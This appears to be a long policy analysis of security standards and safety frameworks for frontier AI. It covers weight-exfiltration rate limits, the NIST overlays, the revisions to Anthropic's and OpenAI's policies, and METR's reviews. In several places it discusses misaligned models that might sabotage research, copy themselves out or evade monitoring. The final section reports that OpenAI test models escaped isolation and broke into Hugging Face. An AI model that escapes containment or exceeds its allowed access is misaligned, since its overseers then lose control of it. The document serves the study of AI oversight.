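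time to steal the weights = size of the weights / rate limit.

For example, a hypothetical 2 terabytes of weights would take 23 days to copy out at 1 megabyte per second, and more than six years at 10 kilobytes per second. But the model's legitimate answers have to leave through the same channel. At about four bytes per token, 10 kilobytes per second is enough for 50 AI agents that each write 50 tokens per second, which would be very restrictive for a company that wants thousands of agents doing research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which would cut the six years to about a year and a half.

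The draft leaves the actual limit to each company. RAND's experts had disagreed about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful, while others called it both ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. The limit also can't protect small secrets, such as a few lines of code describing a better training method, which would leave in a fraction of a second. Thiergart considers such secrets much harder to secure than weights.

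NIST control **AC-4(15)**, "Detection of Unsanctioned Information", requires checks for forbidden material when information moves between security domains, and lets the organisation define what is forbidden. The overlay defines it as "adversarial content", such as training data that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model. A company must hold all outside data in a separate staging area until the data passes automated screening.

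Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so they also require companies to invest in research on detection. As with the empty cell in the imagined model's table, an assessor can confirm that the screening exists but not that it is enough. Human review doesn't solve this, because the control covers only data that the automated system has flagged or could not judge, so a planted document that fools the system never reaches a reviewer.

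**PE-2(3), "Restrict Unescorted Access".** NIST lets organisations choose which authorisations a person needs to enter a facility alone, and a security clearance is one option. Under the overlay, even staff with the highest clearance must work in pairs, and everyone else needs an escort. Private companies can't grant government clearances, so the task force designed a substitute with five sensitivity levels. Staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's. Those at the top two levels also have interviews, and the company rescreens those at the highest level every 13 months.

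### The standard's own doubts

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but are unsure whether it is strong enough without government help. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that using official US clearances would also be difficult, because they take too long for the AI industry and the industry depends heavily on technical staff who are not US citizens.

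Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether better detection of adversarial data will be developed, and whether any long-distance link is safe from a leading state. The draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It prohibits direct connections between enclaves at different sites. Any transfer above the rate limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centers. They speculate that sites might exchange training updates on such media once a day.

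The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit its facilities. Whether this gives meaningful assurance is a less prominent question, posed in an appendix, but it may matter just as much. The case of the defence contractor that gave itself 104 points when a consultant's figure was −142 is a good reason to doubt such self-accreditation.

Version 0.1 also leaves out measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside computers. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such models, and expect later versions to do more. A rate limit, for example, slows theft by either. But the standard is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research, where models would do much of the work inside the secure network and could sabotage the research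 without having to break in. Outside the enclaves, they could run experiments in confined environments using code that has not had full human review.

The timetable is tight even for defending against human attackers. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, so protection ready in 2029 could be a year late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the host organisation's project page, also states that AI research will likely reach the relevant thresholds before any company reaches SL5.

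### Which baseline to build on

NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems begin from a lower tier. In an annotated outline released in January, NIST (2026) assumed that the AI system has a moderate impact rating and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, though it said it might revise this. A moderate rating suits the outline's examples, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, but a model that could help a thief kill people would be rated high under NIST's definitions because of the possible loss of life.

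The outline also changes much less than the SL5 draft does. It adds explanation to all eleven of its sample controls, which include "Prevent Exfiltration", and recommends how to fill in a blank in one of them. It adds no new requirement wording to any of the eleven.

NIST plans five volumes: an overview and overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The developers' volume is the most relevant to frontier companies. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would connect the catalog to the agency's existing advice on secure development and managing misuse.

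NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. But in early December 2026, the January outline was still the newest draft on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The name changed in October after an executive order told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In November NIST (2026) also released a draft of a new edition of the list of attacks the overlays are based on. The new edition focuses on AI agents, and comments on the draft were due by 18 December.

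A high baseline seems a better foundation for frontier developers, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends one. The think tank compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data center where a single company trains frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that nobody designed them for this one. It identified six gaps:

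- Ordinary defences inspect traffic entering and leaving a building, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between machines inside it.
- An intruder who takes over the systems that manage the machines can spread through the whole cluster.
- AI chips and network equipment add a lot of hardware and built-in software that a company has to trust, and there are few suppliers to choose from.
- A checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training in case of a crash, is also a portable copy for a thief. Existing standards do not protect checkpoints well enough.
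- Monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
- Standards for ordinary data centers rarely deal adequately with the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, which a skilled spy can read from a distance.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, is less detailed. Under its safety and security chapter, each developer states which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. That minimum is close to RAND's OC3. The chapter then lists measures such as encrypting the weights, restricting access to them and commissioning outside security reviews. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, much as NIST allows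 compensating controls. But there is only one list, so a developer that also expects attacks by states has to work out the extra measures itself.

### What carried over and what had to be new

The template's numbered controls, blanks and overlay format carried over most easily, as did much of its content, including access rules, supplier checks and limits on which software may run. For hardware supply chains, the SL5 draft mostly tells companies to follow existing NIST guidance.

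Chips needed much more new work. Weights have to be unencrypted while the model runs, so the draft requires AI chips that keep their memory hidden from the rest of the computer and resist physical tampering. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. The catalog's SC-49 does call for hardware-enforced separation, but requiring it in a purchase contract does not make such chips available. Manufacturers must design these features years in advance, so the task force wants AI companies to negotiate with them now. RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 would probably also need help from the national security community, and Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

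### Estimates of where developers stand

The best-supported statement about developers' levels is that none has reached SL5. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024, Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can defend frontier AI against the most capable states while making full use of it, and the Institute for Security and Technology agrees that current best practice falls short.

The public figures for levels below SL5 are estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some seemed much lower. Thiergart acknowledged that the companies do not publish this information. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, similarly puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic says it has implemented the ASL-3 security standard, which it wrote itself.

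The companies' claims about biological weapons concern extremists rather than states. RAND places well-resourced terrorist groups in OC3, so the claims hold only at roughly SL3 or above. If Thiergart was right, some companies were below SL3 a few months before they were all making such claims.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let unauthorised people reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model is different from copying its weights, so the incident doesn't disprove an SL3 claim. But the attackers who breached Target also got in through a contractor, and the SL3 list requires suppliers' security to match the company's own.

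A company could provide much better evidence without showing attackers how its defences work. It could have outside testers publish which of RAND's measures were in place, what class of attacker the testers imitated, how long they tried and whether they reached the weights.

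## What AI companies' frameworks specify and how they have changed

Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, decides which models need it, and can change it with its board's approval. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar freedom with their own frameworks. For these frameworks to work like baselines, an outside assessor with full access to the company must be able to determine whether it meets each requirement. A requirement that can't be assessed this way can still do some good if staff take it seriously, but outsiders can't verify whether they do.

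### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| A model crosses the threshold if it could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
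| Replace the scarce experts needed to design novel weapons of this kind | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups; probably weight security at about RAND's SL4 |
| Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, because people rely on it and give it access to sensitive assets | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
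| Automate the work of top research teams, or greatly accelerate it | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work; systematic tests of the models' behaviour | Arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

The policy's first threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Crossing it triggers filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers", which are AI models that screen prompts and answers. It also triggers access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters, continual attacks by testers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and "a number of noteworthy security controls".

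An assessor could answer yes or no to some of this. For example, a tester could run the same attacks against the current filters and the first version, if Anthropic has kept a copy. But "significantly help" has no numerical threshold, and almost any company has a number of noteworthy security controls.

For models that could replace weapons experts, Anthropic thinks the industry will probably need security at about SL4, but its own plan guarantees only the strength of ASL-3. An assessor who found Anthropic at ASL-3 would have to report that it fully complied with its plan but fell short of its recommendation for the industry.

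The research threshold is the hardest to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Because gains compound, doubling the speed of progress means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times, so a year at double speed would bring a gain of about 81 times.

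Anthropic's speed test compares the pace of progress with both the pace the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. An assessor could check the observed pace against records, but the expected pace is a counterfactual estimate. In July Anthropic also clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A company could therefore hand much of its research to AI without doubling its pace of progress.

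The procedural requirements are much easier to check. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months and share the full text with at least 200 employees. About once a year, it will also commission an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is close to what Haddon-Cave criticized in audits of military safety cases. Separate outside reviews of the Risk Reports cover substance. The policy requires them only when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the trust that helps govern the company requests one.

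One of Anthropic's promises about its Risk Reports comes close to creating a baseline. Once a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice consistent with the description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. Readers can therefore compare each report's safeguards with those in the previous one. But a federal agency has to justify removing a control in a plan that officials approve, whereas Anthropic may explain a change months after making it.

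### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This threshold is much better for an assessor than "significantly help", because a tester can run the model against a copy of a well-protected system and see whether it gets in. "Many" would be clearer as a number, but a model that broke into 20 of 25 such systems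 would qualify on any sensible reading.

The safeguard half of the commitment is weaker because an assessor can't judge whether a risk is "sufficiently" small until someone specifies how small it should be. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes that judgment case by case. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then advises senior leaders on whether the model is safe enough to release. Senior leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Unlike a federal authorising official, these leaders don't receive an assessor's findings on a fixed list of controls.

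According to Anthropic (2026), Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming left the terms "severe harm" and "internal deployment" unclear, and an assessor would need to know what they meant before accepting or rejecting any claim that depended on them.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The broadest comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. It scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave supporting passages, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. One criterion, for example, is whether a company has a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a position in detail, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft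 scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The median score was 0%.

A company's overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆₅s₆₅,

where each s is the score on one criterion and the weights w add up to 1. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

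| Group of criteria | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks them, what the company discloses | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and continued monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: known dangers, unknown ones, and how they could cause harm | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and which measurements show it | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

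The four ceilings average 54%, the same as the overall ceiling, which suggests that each group counts for a quarter of the total. If so, a company at the median could raise its total by about 14 points (0.25 × 55), from 18% to 32%, by improving its governance score from 20% to 75%. It would then be almost level with Anthropic without adding any safeguards to its models. Good governance is valuable, but the total is a poor guide to how well a company protects its models.

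Stelling and colleagues acknowledge related limits. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scoring also required judgment. Their benchmark came from a 2025 paper led by Campos, who also worked on the study, so a low score partly means that a company didn't follow SaferAI's preferred design. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study, so the 34% score applies to a version that is no longer in force.

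Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final decision. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later rather than specify them. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The researchers concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to holding them to account.

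### Aviation and nuclear power as the standard

The criteria come largely from older high-risk industries, including aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues caution that low scores may be natural for a field as young as AI risk management.

There is good reason to demand more of AI than those industries achieved at the same age. Airlines became safer partly by learning from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. Some AI accidents could be irreversible or global, leaving little chance to learn from them. Models may also improve faster than the safeguards, and a capable enough model might hide a dangerous ability from its testers. These risks all support deciding on safeguards beforehand.

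However, some of the criteria depend on knowledge that AI companies don't have. Under the benchmark, a company states the greatest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity, then chooses paired measures of danger and protection. If the danger measure, such as a score on a biology test, passes a set level, the protection measure, such as a filter's error rate, must reach a matching level, or the company pauses. This design is sensible and would make an excellent tier, but AI companies lack the failure rates that nuclear engineers use to estimate risk. A company that had to publish a number today would largely be guessing, and a precise guess might reassure people more than it should.

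The federal baselines wouldn't do very well on this criterion either, since FIPS 199 defines its impact levels in the kind of wording that Stelling and colleagues mark down. But each federal rating at least leads to a definite list of controls. In most AI frameworks, both the rating and the required safeguards are vague, so an assessor has no definite starting point.

The comparison is therefore fairer for some criteria than for others. Companies can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without a new science of AI, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The peer ceiling is highest for governance and lowest for risk analysis, as one would expect if companies could borrow governance practices from other industries but still had to invent methods of risk analysis. Companies have much less excuse for a low score on governance than for one on risk analysis.

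### ASL-3 from promise to practice

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted its first version in September of that year. Anthropic's policy set out "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), a series of increasingly strict safeguards similar to laboratory biosafety levels. The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

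The policy has changed eight times since. The last column of the table is a judgment about whether each change tightened or loosened the commitments.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Describes the results ASL-3 must achieve rather than specific safeguards; allows six months between some tests instead of three | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programs; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
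| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from ASL-3 security | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates Anthropic's plans from its advice to the industry; adds Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold and the company's freedom to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
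| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; lets fewer staff see full Risk Reports; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

When Anthropic released version 2.0, it published 17 security measures planned for ASL-3. They are still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) and closely resemble a control baseline. Staff would need a colleague's approval and a hardware key to reach the weights, and their access would be temporary. Employees' computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would place fake model weights on its network as bait for intruders. An assessor could check whether nearly all of the measures were in place, but Anthropic labelled them "non-binding", so omitting one would not have broken the policy.

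The same update disclosed four ways Anthropic had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around a required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had much effect on safety, which is plausible. But it responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests, arguing that rushed tests were worse. It also dropped the fixed number for the safety margin, arguing that nobody could yet estimate the margin with confidence. Both arguments are reasonable, although lengthening an interval after a missed deadline is a warning sign in any audit file.

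The change on 14 May 2025 was shorter, but its timing was more controversial because Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) excluded from the security standard only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore stopped covering, for example, a highly skilled engineer with a grudge or a junior employee being blackmailed by a foreign government.

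Anthropic argued that ASL-3 exists mainly to stop large numbers of people from getting weapons advice from an unguarded model. It considered a prompt that defeats the filters a likelier route to that than theft, and it thought few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated research, it saw the danger as sabotage by the model rather than theft. The argument about weapons advice is less convincing than it looks, because one thief can publish the weights and permanently give everyone an unguarded model. Having fewer potential thieves lowers the risk, but the risk may still be too high with only a handful.

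Despite these changes, ASL-3 is the best evidence that tiers can influence what an AI company builds. Anthropic says the standard led it to develop more accurate filters for dangerous biology and chemistry, and that some competitors have since introduced similar ones. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and Anthropic activated them before it had proof that its models had crossed the threshold. ASL-4 and ASL-5, which never had a full list of safeguards, had no comparable effect.

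### Version 3.0 and the end of the stopping rule

Version 2.2 opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with the two lists in the table of thresholds. Anthropic stated that it could not commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived before it ended. Second, the US federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, the company doubted that it could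 reach the higher tiers alone, and cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Whether this is right depends on how much risk the company removes by stopping and how much its rivals add as a result.

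Suppose a careful company adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe and two careless rivals add 2 points each, for a total of about 4.5. If the careful company stops and each rival becomes 0.1 points more dangerous, perhaps because it gains customers and hurries, the total falls to 4.2. If each becomes 0.3 points more dangerous, the total rises to 4.6. Stopping lowers the total unless it adds more than 0.5 points to the rivals' combined risk. Anthropic's policy has no estimate of the risk the company adds or of how much its stopping would increase its rivals' risk. If the company relies on this argument to justify a high level of risk, the policy requires it to analyse its competitors, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.

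Once a model has crossed the research threshold, the policy still requires Anthropic to delay it in two situations. In one, the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic must then at least match them. Neither rule applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and the one in which people would most want a company to stop.

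Two months before version 3.0, Stelling and colleagues warned that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together. Their warning is the most serious criticism of the new approach, because each company can truthfully say that its rivals leave it no choice. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Anthropic at least publishes its reasons and keeps the old versions online, so readers can see what it removed.

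Anthropic should have explained more fully why it removed the threshold for entry-level AI research from its policy. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate such research would trigger extra duties. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, and version 3.4 has no entry-level threshold. The main duty, a written case about the risk of sabotage by the model, remains in the Risk Reports, but removing a tier just as models approach it is bound to look convenient.

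The public goals that came with version 3.0 are more specific than much of the policy. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around Anthropic's weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with reward programs it had run from April to September. An assessor could check this by comparing the two sets of findings, but Anthropic graded itself and then took the goal off the active list. A baseline would make matching the outside testers a continuing requirement, and regular testing is the work that organisations in the card industry let lapse.

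EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy on the speed of AI research by that date, or explain why it has not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still rejects a general halt to AI development but argues for slowing down. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its safety framework in November, shortly before its planned stock market listing. The campaign group Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

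*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This suggests that a company may stop even without a firm stopping rule. A voluntary pause protects people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts, but nobody outside Anthropic can rely on the company to pause next time.

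### Drift or tailoring?

Anthropic did most of what NIST requires of an organisation that tailors a baseline. It published reasons for its main changes, and its current policy requires the board to approve each change. Judged on procedure alone, the revisions look more like tailoring than like the quiet decline that Verizon recorded.

When a federal agency tailors its own security plan, NIST's baseline stays the same, so anyone can compare the two. Anthropic changes the baseline itself. An assessor checking ASL-3 after 14 May 2025 would have found no insider exception to question, because the standard no longer covered insiders. For anyone who reads it, the public changelog partly makes up for this.

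The insider change is best described as tailoring with a weak justification. ASL-3 as a whole has held up fairly well, since Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as before, even if the details change. Version 3.0 went much further than tailoring. Risk Reports don't qualify as a compensating control, because they protect less well than a promise to stop. Anthropic was honest about withdrawing that promise, and may have been right that a lone company couldn't keep it. The withdrawal was still checklist drift, because the wording loosened and the protection it was meant to secure became less certain.

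### OpenAI's changes in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI added checks earlier in a model's life. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, internal models that might evade oversight. OpenAI stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in a separate document. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company therefore has good reason to write the enforceable document cautiously and put its more ambitious promises elsewhere.

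The bigger changes began in August, as OpenAI's models approached the Critical level for cyberattack. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described new monitoring that would add 20% to the computing needed during development, as well as a pause in advanced training. Because OpenAI spends so much on computing, the monitoring is a substantial cost and better evidence of commitment than a promise. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

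During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. OpenAI therefore accepts the older industries' standard as the right one in the long run, but excuses falling short of it for now on much the same grounds as Stelling and colleagues do.

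This moves the argument much earlier. Under the 2025 framework, a model at High needed adequate safeguards only before release, but a model could sabotage work or escape its test environment during training.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. An assessor could easily confirm that each review took place on time by comparing its date with the date staff or customers first got access. Judging the quality of a review requires someone who can read the safety case and test the model.

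Some of the research safeguards would fit directly into a control catalog. Frontier training runs without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and a central system can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An outsider could test the 35-second limit in an afternoon by ordering a halt without warning and timing it.

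The 35-second figure only describes what OpenAI's system can do, so the company could abandon it more easily than a requirement. In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training safeguards. It could make 35 seconds the maximum in that framework for every model at Critical, much as an agency fills in a blank in AC-2, and have an assessor repeat the test each quarter.

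## Outside checks on AI companies and the rules being written

Timing a shutdown is one of the easier tasks for an outside assessor. In 2026 outsiders also attempted harder ones, such as judging whether a company's models might cause a catastrophe and whether its safeguards would prevent one. METR has published several of these reviews, many of them about Anthropic. The White House, California and members of Congress are working out who should write the rules for AI companies and who should check them.

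### Low risk because the models are limited

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes eight numbered claims in its section on misaligned models. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skill to do harm without anyone noticing. The later claims about safeguards are more modest. Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned throughout and nobody had found out.

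Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

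For a scheme whose higher tiers rely on safeguards, the reason for the rating matters more than the rating. A bank with an empty vault can go for years without a robbery, and nobody learns from this whether the locks work. For a misaligned model,

chance of catastrophe = P(able to cause one) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries).

If these were, for illustration, 1%, 10% and 50%, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.05%, even though the safeguards fail half the time. If a later model had a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changed, the chance of catastrophe would rise fiftyfold, to 2.5%. The safeguards would have to fail only 1% of the time to bring it back to 0.05%. The absence of a catastrophe with the earlier model would be almost no evidence that they were that reliable.

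Anthropic disclosed that its filters against dangerous chemistry and biology had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the past risk. The gap is worrying because these filters are the best example of a tier changing what an AI company builds. Depending on where the gap was, an assessor who sent the filters a few forbidden questions every month might have found it much sooner.

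METR also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and reported in October that it had found gaps.

### A model on the edge of a tier

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, partly based on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to establish much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. An assessor who checked only procedure would have confirmed that Anthropic produced a report but missed the problems with the survey.

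METR had much more information when it reviewed the August report, because Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

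METR and Anthropic can agree about the risk and still disagree about the threshold, which determines the safeguards that apply in a tiered scheme. Better tests would help, but according to the August commentary, models have already reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. A scheme with a definite list of safeguards for each tier therefore also needs a rule for models whose tier is in doubt. The cautious rule would be to apply the higher tier until the company can show that the model belongs in the lower one.

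Readers cannot easily judge this disagreement for themselves. On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

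In the October review of misalignment, by contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but redacted nothing. Deeper access gave METR better evidence but made everyone else rely more on METR's judgment.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human oversight, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra also doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. This makes it harder to write a baseline. NIST could improve its catalog after the Microsoft intrusion because a public inquiry had explained what went wrong, and an evaluator's confidential findings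 would not have the same effect.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best public evidence about AI safeguards under strain comes from an accident in July 2026. During internal tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped the isolation meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally. CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the models' behaviour the same day.

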